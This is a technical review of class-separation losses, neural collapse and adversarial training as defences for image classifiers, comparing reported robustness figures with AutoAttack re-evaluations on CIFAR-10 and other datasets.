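If w̄ is the average of the other prototypes, the sum is f − w̄. The two copies of f cancel, leaving a gradient of 2(w̄ − w_y). Every example of a class therefore gets the same push, however far it is from its prototype, so the squared loss shifts the whole class without drawing its examples together. In the example, the loss is −24 at 1, −32 at 0 and −40 at −1, and it keeps falling as f moves further in the negative direction. Clusters can still look tighter in a plot because the distances between them have grown.

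Scaling up the features and prototypes can also lower both versions of the loss without making the classes any easier to tell apart. In the example, multiplying them by 10 takes the plain loss from −6 to −60 and the squared loss from −24 to −2,400.

### Side branches at three depths

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used a ResNet-110, which they divided into six "layers", three of which are stacks of 36 convolutions each. They applied the loss after the second stack (layer 3), the third stack (layer 4) and a fully connected layer with 1,024 outputs (layer 5). Layer 6 computes the class scores.

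A convolutional stack produces many two-dimensional maps, which hold too many numbers for computing distances to be practical. A small side path, called an auxiliary branch, therefore averages each map to a single number. This gives 256 features after layer 4 and 128 after layer 3, and one more fully connected layer turns the 128 into 512. Each depth has its own set of prototypes.

Mustafa and colleagues trained with cross-entropy alone at first, because clusters form faster that way, and then added the new loss. They reported that training took 8.6 hours (300 passes through the data at about 103 seconds each), compared with 1.2 hours for an ordinary network (164 passes at 26 seconds each). The network classifies new images with its softmax output, not the prototypes.

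### Two propositions

The theory concerns all the feature vectors that an attacker can reach from an image x,

P_ε(x) = { φ(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Mustafa and colleagues call this set the adversarial polytope, although for a deep network it need not be convex. In their first proposition, they claim that reducing the overlap between the reachable sets of images from different classes lowers the attacker's success. If the attacker can reach the same feature vector from a cat and from a dog, any classifier that uses those features gets one of them wrong. But removing the overlap isn't enough. Suppose that on a line the attacker can move the cat's feature anywhere from 0 to 3 and the dog's anywhere from 4 to 7. A boundary at 3.5 protects both images, but if the boundary is at 2, the attacker can still move the cat's feature across it.

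In the second proposition, λ is the greatest distance from the centre of a reachable set to its edge, and m is the distance between the two closest examples of different classes. If m > 2λ, the attacker cannot reach a boundary halfway between them. The bound d/(2K) follows from the same reasoning, with K times the size of the perturbation in place of λ. At ε = 0.03, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 size of up to 1.66, so λ can be as large as 1.66K. Without further knowledge of the network, m must therefore be more than 3.3K to guarantee that the boundary is out of reach.

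The loss enlarges m but does not bound λ, which depends on the features of perturbed images. Without adversarial training, the loss acts only on clean images. Scaling up the features does not help, because it enlarges m and λ by the same factor. Mustafa and colleagues did not measure λ, yet they describe the growing distance between prototypes during training as producing "a guaranteed robustness". They also plot a few attacked images whose features stay with the right class. Each plotted point comes from a perturbation that PGD found, so it gives only a lower limit on how far the features could move.

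Applying the loss at several depths does not fix the argument, because even if an image's features stay near their own class at layer 3, the later layers can still map them to the wrong class.

### The reported robustness

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at ε = 0.03, slightly below 8/255. BIM and PGD each took ten steps. The last column is for a network also trained on PGD-perturbed images.

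| Attack | Cross-entropy | Prototype loss | Prototype loss and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80 | 90.45 | 91.89 |
| FGSM | 21.4 | 67.7 | 74.9 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.6 | 37.3 | 51.8 |
| PGD, built on a different network | 29.1 | 76.4 | 88.8 |

A network trained only on unperturbed images had 27.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with almost zero for the baseline, and its clean accuracy was only 0.35 points lower.

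The attacks used to test prototype conformity loss were mild. In 2019 Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD with ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps move a colour value by at most ε, so a value that starts at random near one end of its allowed range can't reach the other end. The journal version gives the step as ε/4, which removes this limit, but keeps the ten steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a constant c that sets how much it favours misclassification over a small perturbation, and they tried only fixed values. In their comparison with other defences, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 63.5% to 41.1% as c rose from 0.001 to 0.01 to 0.1, and it showed no sign of levelling off at 0.1, the largest value in the comparison.

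In their comparison on MNIST, the prototype network kept 62.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.15, or 80.2% with adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 93.7%.

### Which depth mattered

Mustafa and colleagues then applied the loss at different depths of the CIFAR-10 network and repeated the tests at ε = 0.03. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Loss applied at | Clean | PGD | FGSM |
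|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 90.80 | 0.01 | 21.40 |
| Layer 1 | 74.30 | 0.01 | 23.71 |
| Layer 2 | 81.92 | 8.04 | 30.96 |
| Layer 3 | 88.75 | 10.47 | 33.74 |
| Layer 4 | 90.51 | 11.90 | 39.90 |
| Layer 5 | 91.11 | 13.56 | 47.02 |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 90.63 | 20.70 | 55.36 |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45 | 27.23 | 67.71 |

Early layers can't yet separate the classes, and forcing layer 1 to do so lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Applying the loss at later layers gave better results, and applying it at three depths together doubled the accuracy under PGD attack compared with layer 5 alone.

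The journal version also compares the prototype loss with other losses applied at the same three places in the network. One of these, contrastive loss, acts on pairs of images, pulling together those of one class and pushing the others at least a set distance apart. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 6.93% with center loss, 24.5% with contrastive loss, 25.51% with triplet loss and 27.2% with the prototype loss. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where the prototype loss reached 25.9% and the others at most 9.1%. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the advantage to the terms that push classes apart.

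All of these figures measure resistance to the same ten-step PGD attack, so they rank the networks by robustness only if that attack comes close to the best possible one.

### The checks for gradient masking

Mustafa and colleagues knew that better attacks had defeated many defences, and they discussed three of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had described.

- Attacks with many steps should beat an attack with one step. They did, since PGD left 27.2% and FGSM 67.7%.
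- Attacks with access to the weights should beat attacks without it. Perturbations built on a VGG-19, a different network trained on clean images, left 76.4%.
- A larger budget should make the attack more successful, up to complete success. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as ε grew.

Mustafa and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which PGD increases the sum of cross-entropy and the prototype loss, using the learned prototypes. Accuracy fell from 27.2% to 27.09%, and from 46.7% to 44.75% for the adversarially trained network. They concluded that their defence did not mask gradients.

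### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein included the network in their 2020 survey, with these results at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.16% |
| Reported by Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% |
| Improved PGD on cross-entropy | 8.16% |
| Improved PGD on the rescaled objective, nine target classes | 1.13% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.28% |

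AutoAttack caused the network to misclassify 99.7% of the images it had classified correctly. So for almost all of these images, the reachable set crossed the decision boundary despite the separation in feature space.

Croce and Hein describe the network as a publicly available ResNet-110. It was most likely the version without adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues released code with a single result for their method, 89.55% accuracy on clean images and 31.10% under PGD, and with separate scripts for adversarial training. Both figures are close to those in the survey, whereas the adversarially trained networks had clean accuracies of 91.28% and 91.89% and PGD accuracies above 42%.

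### Why the checks missed it

Cross-entropy attacks failed on the Max-Mahalanobis center loss network because of the scale of its scores, and changing the attack's objective was enough to break it. For the prototype conformity loss network, the objective made little difference. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD on cross-entropy with 100 steps and five random restarts, and varied only the step size. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

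| Step size | Prototype loss | Madry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 17.04 | 44.93 |
| ε/4 | 13.79 | 44.83 |
| 2ε | 4.39 | 46.46 |

More steps and restarts alone roughly halved the reported 32.32%, and the largest step size, 2ε, lowered it much further. The allowed range for each colour value is 2ε wide, so a step of that size moves every value to one end of the range or the other. This is a crude way to increase the loss, and on most networks, including Madry and colleagues', it works worse than small steps. Croce and Hein suspect that defences of this kind make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods, so something closer to an informed random search works better. The gradients had not vanished, but following them in small steps was often ineffective.

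The three checks are poor at catching this. PGD beat FGSM because the gradients still carried some information, but that comparison only ranks two weak attacks. PGD also easily beat perturbations transferred from a VGG-19, which are weaker still. The network would have passed this check even against Square Attack, a much stronger gradient-free attack, which left 33.91% accuracy, more than ten-step PGD left. Accuracy falls to zero at a large enough ε under almost any working attack, so that result is weak evidence of robustness at ε = 0.03.

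The joint attack was weak because it used the same short search and because the prototype loss gave it a poor direction. Increasing the squared loss moves the features along w̄ − w_y, towards the average of all the other classes rather than any one of them. AutoAttack, by contrast, targets nine wrong classes in turn and keeps whichever attack works.

### The adversarially trained version and the authors' response

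The AutoAttack result does not establish whether the 46.7% that Mustafa and colleagues reported with adversarial training is accurate. There is reason to expect some real robustness in that case, because the network also trains on perturbed images. This training acts on the features that determine λ, at least in the directions that the training attack finds.

The size of the claim is harder to believe. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here it rose from 90.45% to 91.89%. Of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein's survey tested at 8/255, all seven with more than 91% clean accuracy kept less than 35% under AutoAttack. Some later networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, combine about 93% clean accuracy with about 71% robust accuracy, but they train on 50 million extra synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, Mustafa and colleagues reported 36.1%, while the better of the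 survey's two networks kept 28.42%. The 46.7% is best read as an upper limit, and the true figure is probably well below it.

The journal version, *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, does not respond to Croce and Hein. In it, Mustafa and colleagues report the three checks and the joint attack, and conclude that the defence does not mask gradients. The paper was published in September 2021, but its newest references date from 2019, so they probably finished it before AutoAttack appeared. Their code page does not mention AutoAttack either, and lists the network's robustness as 31.10% under PGD.

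A later defence, *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2022), also applies its loss at several depths, but uses the separation between classes to build stronger perturbed images. It then trains the network to keep each perturbed image close to its original and far from the image of another class that guided the perturbation. Unlike the prototype loss on clean images, this objective acts on λ directly.

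## Neural collapse: ordinary training already separates the classes

The Max-Mahalanobis and prototype losses rest on the belief that ordinary training leaves the classes too close together or each class too spread out. A year after the prototype loss appeared, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that ordinary cross-entropy training comes close to the desired geometry if it runs long enough. They trained 480 image classifiers on seven data sets and continued well past the point where a network gets almost every training image right. Late in training, the features of each class shrank towards their mean and the class means moved into the simplex arrangement, which they called neural collapse. The networks were trained without any defence against adversarial perturbations, and networks like them are easy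 to attack.

### Four properties and their measures

Papyan and colleagues describe collapse by four properties, each with a measure that falls towards zero during training. In the table, C is the number of classes, S_w is the average covariance of the features around their class means, and S_b is the covariance of the class means around the average of all features. S_b⁺ is the inverse of S_b, restricted to the directions in which the class means differ.

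| Property | Late in training | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | The features of a class shrink to the class mean | tr(S_w S_b⁺) / C |
| NC2, simplex arrangement | The class means lie equally far from the overall average, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1) | Relative variation of their lengths, and average deviation of the cosines from −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3, self-duality | The output layer's weight vectors line up with the class means | Squared distance between the two sets of vectors, after rescaling each set to the same total length |
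| NC4, nearest class mean | The network picks the class whose mean is nearest | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

The first measure inverts Fisher's ratio. In the earlier example, two classes on a line have means 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each. S_w is 1 and S_b is 4, so the measure is (1/4)/2 = 0.125, the reciprocal of Fisher's ratio of 8. Like Fisher's ratio, it does not depend on scale.

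The last two properties follow from the first two. Papyan and colleagues proved that once the features have collapsed to a simplex, the best output layer has weight vectors proportional to the class means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

### Why a model of the last layer predicts it

*Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the usual explanation of neural collapse, the unconstrained features model. This model drops every layer except the last and lets training adjust each example's feature vector freely. Training then minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the features and the output weights.

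If the examples of one class have different feature vectors, replacing each vector with the class mean cannot raise the average loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the features. The replacement also lowers the average squared length of the vectors, which reduces the penalty. At the minimum, all the examples of a class must therefore share one feature vector, which is NC1.

A similar argument about scores explains the simplex. With three classes, suppose the correct score exceeds the two wrong ones by an average of 4. If both gaps are 4, the loss is 0.036. If they are 2 and 6, it is 0.129. Equal gaps give the lowest loss for a given average, and the simplex gives the largest equal gaps for vectors of limited length. Pang and colleagues' averaging proof for the Max-Mahalanobis centres uses much the same geometry.

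The penalty explains an apparent conflict with Pang and colleagues, who argued that softmax losses let features spread out. Without a penalty, nothing fixes where the features end up. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, plays a similar role in real networks.

How the optimiser applies weight decay affects whether collapse occurs. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran more than 3,900 training runs and found collapse with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, but not with AdamW. Part of the reason is that the class weight vectors of a collapsed network must sum to zero. The cross-entropy gradient for the weight vector of class j is the feature vector times p_j − 1 if j is the correct class and times p_j otherwise. These factors sum to zero over the classes, so under plain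 gradient descent the loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and only weight decay can bring it to zero. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the updates no longer cancel, and it applies weight decay outside the rescaling, where it is too weak to make up for this.

In one comparison on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, NC1 ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW. Even the AdamW value was 97% lower than at the start of training. A network can therefore have fairly compact classes without reaching the full simplex.

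*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory beyond the last layer. It proves that the best solutions for certain complete networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as the networks get deeper.

Papyan and colleagues gave a second argument for the simplex. Suppose that every class mean has length at most 1 and that the features carry normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation σ. The probability of error then shrinks roughly as e^(−β/σ²), and the largest possible β is C/(4(C − 1)), which only a simplex achieves. This β is half the squared distance from a class mean to the nearest boundary, so maximising it is the same problem that Pang and colleagues had solved in 2018. The noise model and the unconstrained features model both leave out the input image, so they cannot be used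 to determine how far an attacker who alters the image can move the features.

### The first robustness claim

Papyan and colleagues claimed that collapse makes networks more robust. They tested 100 images per network with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and divided the length of the perturbation by the length of the image. Between the first epoch with no or almost no training errors and the last epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The mean is nearly ten times the median, so a few networks account for most of the average gain.

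The test compares each network with its own earlier state, so a network can improve and still be fragile. It does not measure accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. In the 2019 retest described earlier, PGD almost completely broke an ordinary cross-entropy network.

Neural collapse also describes the training images, whereas an attacker usually alters new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the features of test images do not collapse. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images went with worse test performance. Attacks might therefore succeed only because test features are scattered, which can be checked by attacking the training images.

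### The simplex under attack

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured the four properties of neural collapse on adversarially perturbed training images. They trained two standard image networks, a VGG and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each network trained for 400 epochs, long enough to collapse, and they repeated the main experiments three times. Their main attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and they recomputed the perturbations against the current network throughout training.

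As a control, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same images. This noise is about as large in L2 norm as the largest perturbation the attacker may use, but it hardly affected the collapse. The attack, by contrast, reduced accuracy to zero, and the simplex disappeared. Grouped by their true class, the attacked images had neither compact features nor equally spaced means.

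When Su and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by the class the network predicted, much of the structure came back. The mean of each predicted class pointed in almost the same direction as that class's clean mean, with deviations on the order of 0.2 radians (11°), compared with 96° between the corners of a ten-class simplex. The perturbed features had moved from one corner to near another, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". An untargeted attack could instead have left the features between the corners, because it only raises the loss of the correct class.

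An untargeted attack fills some predicted classes with many more images than others, which distorts the measures. Su and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack that pushed every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on. It succeeded on every image, so the classes stayed equal in size. The means of the perturbed classes again formed equal angles and lined up with the simplex formed by the clean class means, but their lengths differed and the features around them were more scattered.

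This tests the central claim more directly than attacks on the special losses can, because the classes here were as compact and evenly spaced as training could make them. The attacker still moved the features most of the way across the simplex by changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. The remaining differences in length and scatter might help a detector, at least against an attacker who ignores the detector.

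### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training also produced collapse. Once the networks classified both the clean and the perturbed training images perfectly, the features of each set formed a simplex, and the angle between matching corners of the two simplices fell almost to zero. The perturbed features were more scattered around the corners than the clean ones. A nearest-mean classifier built from these features also resisted the attack.

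An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one thus arrange clean training features in nearly the same way. They differ in where they map perturbed images, which the clean features do not show.

The aligned simplices are not essential for robustness either. Su and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss is

−log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̃) ),

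where x̃ is the perturbed image and KL measures how much the network's probabilities for the two images differ. With β = 6, the loss fell close to zero, but collapse was about ten times weaker than under standard adversarial training and no simplex formed. TRADES networks are nevertheless robust. Their classes must still be separable, of course, since the network classifies the training images correctly.

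The aligned simplices were found on images used in training. On perturbed test images, even the robust networks had no simplex, and their accuracy was below 40%.

### Earlier layers

Su and colleagues repeated the measurements at every depth. In ordinary networks, the early layers clustered the perturbed and clean images about equally well, though only loosely. The two sets separated only in later layers. A nearest-mean classifier built on an early layer correctly classified about 40% of the perturbed images, in both the training and test sets, while the full network got none right.

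The 40% probably overstates the early-layer classifier's robustness, because the perturbations were designed to fool the final output. An attack on that classifier would probably do better, just as attacks on the class centres broke the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. The result does show that a small change to the image stays small in the first layers and that later layers amplify it until the features reach another corner. Training losses that act on the last layer shape the end of this process.

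Su and colleagues leave open whether the looser clusters in early layers help robustness or whether the features there are simply more stable. They call the connection between collapse and robustness unclear, and suggest that theory will have to go beyond the unconstrained features model, because that model cannot represent a change to the input.

### Newer attempts to get robustness from geometry

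Two papers from 2026 push the features further towards Fisher's goal, and both ran into the same limit. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, give each class its own block of features. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five. The added loss is the average squared value of all the features outside the block of the correct class,

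L = (1/|O_y|) Σ_(j∈O_y) h_j²,

where h_j is the value of feature j and O_y is the set of features outside the block. Samanta and colleagues show that lowering this loss shrinks the within-class spread outside the block, which is part of the denominator of Fisher's ratio. They also prove a result that they label certified robustness. If h is the clean feature vector, w_k is the output weight vector of class k and h has no component outside its block, the prediction cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

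τ = min over k ≠ y of w_yᵀh / ‖w_y − w_k‖.

But the proof adds the perturbation directly to h, so turning τ into a guarantee for images would require an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant K, as with the Max-Mahalanobis theorem.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method beat cross-entropy under random noise and single-step FGSM, but did only about as well under 20-step PGD. The method is much more useful against wrong training labels. When 90% of the CIFAR-100 labels were random, a linear classifier on its features reached 74.21% accuracy, compared with 52.74% for cross-entropy and 69.70% for center loss.

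Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, penalises the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter whenever it rises above a reference value. The method is for active learning, where a system chooses which images people should label. With labels for 60% of ImageNet-100, the penalty raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 1.74 points to 73.42%. In separate tests of the approach, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was near zero. Alqithami also gives a counterexample showing that the geometry of clean features cannot guarantee robustness by itself. The earlier pair of one-dimensional networks, with identical class means but different boundaries, showed the same thing.

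Researchers still hope to make networks harder to attack by separating their classes. *3D-ANC* (2025) tries this with networks that recognise 3D point clouds, training them to place their class centres at equal angles. Given the failures on images, a convincing test of this method would have to include attacks aimed at the centres themselves.

### What extra separation costs

Separation has a price that has nothing to do with attackers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

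R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

with distance defined as 1 minus the cosine between two feature vectors. R² is 0 if examples of one class are as far apart as any others, and 1 if every class has collapsed to a point. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for other image collections. The table shows five of the losses, with accuracies in per cent. The last column is the average over eight collections when the whole network trained further on the new task.

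| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Food | CIFAR-100 | Cars | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 39.8 | 56.3 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

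Label smoothing trains towards slightly softened labels, the logit penalty keeps the logits small, and cosine softmax is the face-recognition loss without its margin. All the alternatives separated the classes more than cross-entropy did and were more accurate on ImageNet, but their frozen features usually worked less well on other tasks. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

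The nine losses differ in many ways besides separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also tested one loss, cosine softmax, at different temperatures. The temperature is the constant that divides the cosines. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 increased class separation (R²) from 0.634 to 0.770 but left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%. The features became worse for the new task of classifying cars, where accuracy fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

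This is probably because shrinking a class to a point erases the differences among its members. Two car models that ImageNet puts in the same class may end up with almost the same features. The effect reverses when the new task shares classes with the old one. Slightly higher separation helped on a collection of pet photographs, where most of the breeds are also ImageNet classes, and when Kornblith and colleagues relearned the ImageNet classes themselves from 40,000 images.

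The last column shows that the damage is mostly repairable. The networks' earlier layers were similar whatever the loss. The differences were mainly in the last third of each network, which changes a lot during further training. If the output-layer loss has little effect on the earlier layers, it also has little influence on how they respond to a perturbed image.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tried to get the benefits of collapse without its drawbacks by confining it to part of the network. They studied how well a network detects images from classes it was not trained on, and how well it learns to classify them (transfer). Across the layers of a VGG17 network, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60).

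Their network therefore has two parts. In the main part, an added loss pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch,

L = −(1/N) Σ_n log( min over i ≠ n of ‖z_n − z_i‖ ),

where N is the batch size and each z is a feature vector rescaled to length 1. The loss grows without limit if any two examples coincide, so it works against collapse. Two further layers, with weights frozen in a simplex arrangement, then encourage collapse before the output. The main part supplies features for new tasks, and the collapsed part detects unfamiliar images.

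When VGG17 was trained on ImageNet-100, its main part had an average error of 41.85% on new classes across eight collections, compared with 49.54% for an ordinary network. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the collapsed part wrongly accepted 65.10% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 94.92% for the ordinary network. The transfer gain depended heavily on Harun and colleagues also replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation. With batch normalisation, their method's error on new classes was 51.96%, worse than the ordinary network's. A small vision transformer gained almost nothing on transfer (52.63% against 52.68%) but improved by 7 points on detection. Even the best detector wrongly accepted nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images, which had not been altered to evade it.

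## Separation combined with adversarial training

Most of the losses described so far act on the features of clean images, but an attack's success depends on the features of perturbed images. Adversarial training generates perturbed images at every step, so a separation term added to it can act on their features directly. The fair baseline for this combination is adversarial training alone, which already achieves at least 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

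### Triplet loss on perturbed images

Mao, Zhong and colleagues plotted where PGD moves the features of an image in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In an undefended network, the features of perturbed truck images misclassified as birds lay in the middle of the bird cluster. Adversarial training kept some of them out, but most still landed inside. Mao and colleagues wanted the features of perturbed images to stay near their own class, and any that crossed into another class to stop at its edge.

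They used triplet loss, which compares three images: an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. The loss is

L_trip = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m), with D(a, b) = 1 − |cos θ_ab|,

where θ_ab is the angle between the two feature vectors and m is a margin. If the anchor is 0.3 from the positive and 0.2 from the negative, and m = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Once the distances are 0.1 and 0.25, the loss is zero and training leaves the triplet alone. Because of the absolute value, D is largest at a right angle, so the loss never pushes classes further apart than 90°.

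In face recognition, the triplet loss compares an anchor image with a positive from the same class and a negative from another class, all of them clean. Mao and colleagues perturbed the anchor and kept the other two clean. They added this loss to the cross-entropy of the perturbed image, along with a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors. The anchor appears in both distances, so the gradient moves the perturbed image's features towards its own class and away from the wrong one. Swapping the roles of anchor and positive lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under their strongest PGD attack from 50.03% to 49.15%.

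A random image from another class is usually far enough away already that it contributes no gradient, so the choice of negative matters. Searching the whole training set for the nearest one would be slow, and very hard negatives can stall training. Mao and colleagues therefore took the nearest one in a random batch. With a single candidate, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.94%. With batches of 250 to 2,000 candidates, it varied between 50.20% and 51.22% with no clear trend, while the time per training step rose from 1.8 to 6.0 seconds. Clean accuracy rose more, from 81.0% with one candidate to between 86.4% and 88.3%.

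The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD with 20 random restarts. Adversarial logit pairing is an earlier method that makes the class scores of a clean image and its perturbed copy similar. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs.

| Test set and budget | Adversarial training | With logit pairing | With triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.87 | 94.93 | 96.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.21 | 45.98 | 50.03 |
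| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | 19.25 | 19.76 | 20.47 |

The advertised gain of up to 4 points is over logit pairing on CIFAR-10, and separation may not have caused it. Mao and colleagues measured how far misclassified perturbed images lay from the clean images of the wrong class, relative to the typical distance within that class. The triplet loss raised this ratio from 1.31 to 1.85 on MNIST, but only from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10, and did not change it on Tiny ImageNet.

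They also tested detection by fitting one normal distribution per class to the features and treating images with a low density as suspicious. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 61.07% with adversarial training, 63.15% with logit pairing and 69.60% with the triplet loss, which is the advertised gain of about 6 points over logit pairing. An undefended network got 23.95%, so its attacked images looked more typical of a class than clean ones did. On MNIST, the undefended network did about as well as the triplet network (94.83% against 94.94%). The attack targeted only the classifier, so these figures do not cover an attacker who also tries to evade the detector.

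### What AutoAttack left of the gain

Croce and Hein included the triplet network in their 2020 survey. The table compares it with four other CIFAR-10 networks also trained on perturbed images. Accuracies are percentages at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the cross-entropy column is for the improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Network | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack | Reported |
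|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Madry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial, triplet loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21 | 49.65 | 47.41 | 50.03 |
| Adversarial, Max-Mahalanobis center loss | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.48 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial (Engstrom and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 51.72 | 49.25 | 53.29 |
| Adversarial, single-step (Wong and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 83.34 | 45.90 | 43.21 | 46.06 |

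The first two rows are the cleanest comparison available. The architecture is the same, and the clean accuracies match those in Mao and colleagues' tables to the second decimal, so these are almost certainly the same two networks. The triplet network's lead over plain adversarial training shrank from 4.8 points to 3.4. Its robustness is real, because AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy by only 2.6 points, about as much as for Madry and colleagues' network, and Square Attack was less effective than the gradient-based attacks.

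Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially without any separation term, and it was more accurate than the triplet network on both clean and attacked images. Ordinary differences in architecture and training can therefore affect accuracy more than the triplet loss does, so it is unclear whether the triplet loss explains the triplet network's results.

Adversarial training helped the Max-Mahalanobis center loss far less than its designers reported. Accuracy under AutoAttack was zero without adversarial training and 43.48% with it, compared with the reported 55.0%. The attack on cross-entropy also failed against the adversarially trained network, leaving accuracy at 57.07%, which suggests that the scores were still too far apart for it to work well.

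The table doesn't show that the center loss is worse than the triplet loss, because the two models differ in more than their losses. The center-loss model is a ResNet-32, which is much narrower than the triplet-loss WideResNet-34-10 and was over 5 points less accurate on clean images. The table also offers no evidence that the center loss helped, since the survey includes no ResNet-32 with plain adversarial training. The ResNet-18 by Wong and colleagues, trained with single-step perturbations that take little compute, came within 0.3 points of the center-loss model under attack and was more accurate on clean images.

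### Prototypes that attract and repel

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, used the same ResNet-18 and training recipe for every method they compared. Their method, Adv-DPNP, gives each class one vector c_j that serves as both class centre and output weight. All the vectors have length 40, and the score of class j is φ(x)ᵀc_j / 40. For each image, clean or perturbed, the loss combines cross-entropy with center loss.

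Another term pushes each centre away from its nearest rival c′_j. With M classes it is

−(1/M) Σ_j Σ_i |c_ji − c′_ji|^(1/2),

where i runs over the coordinates. The square root makes the push strongest between centres that nearly coincide. Its slope is 5 at a difference of 0.01 and 0.5 at a difference of 1. The last term is the TRADES penalty on differences between clean and perturbed predictions.

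Perturbed images train the network but do not move the class centres c_j, because the gradient of their cross-entropy and center-loss terms stops before it reaches the centres. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues argue that earlier methods made the centres unstable by letting perturbed images move them.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The scatter column shows within-class scatter divided by between-class scatter for perturbed images. This is the inverse of the Fisher ratio, so lower values mean better-separated classes. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, and AT-HE adds an angular margin like ArcFace's.

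| Method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Scatter, perturbed images | Smallest angle between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78 | 48.20 | 0.161 | 64.9° |
| AT-HE | 80.28 | 47.29 | 0.271 | 73.2° |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 0.254 | 74.1° |
| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 0.189 | 58.5° |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 0.084 | 94.5° |

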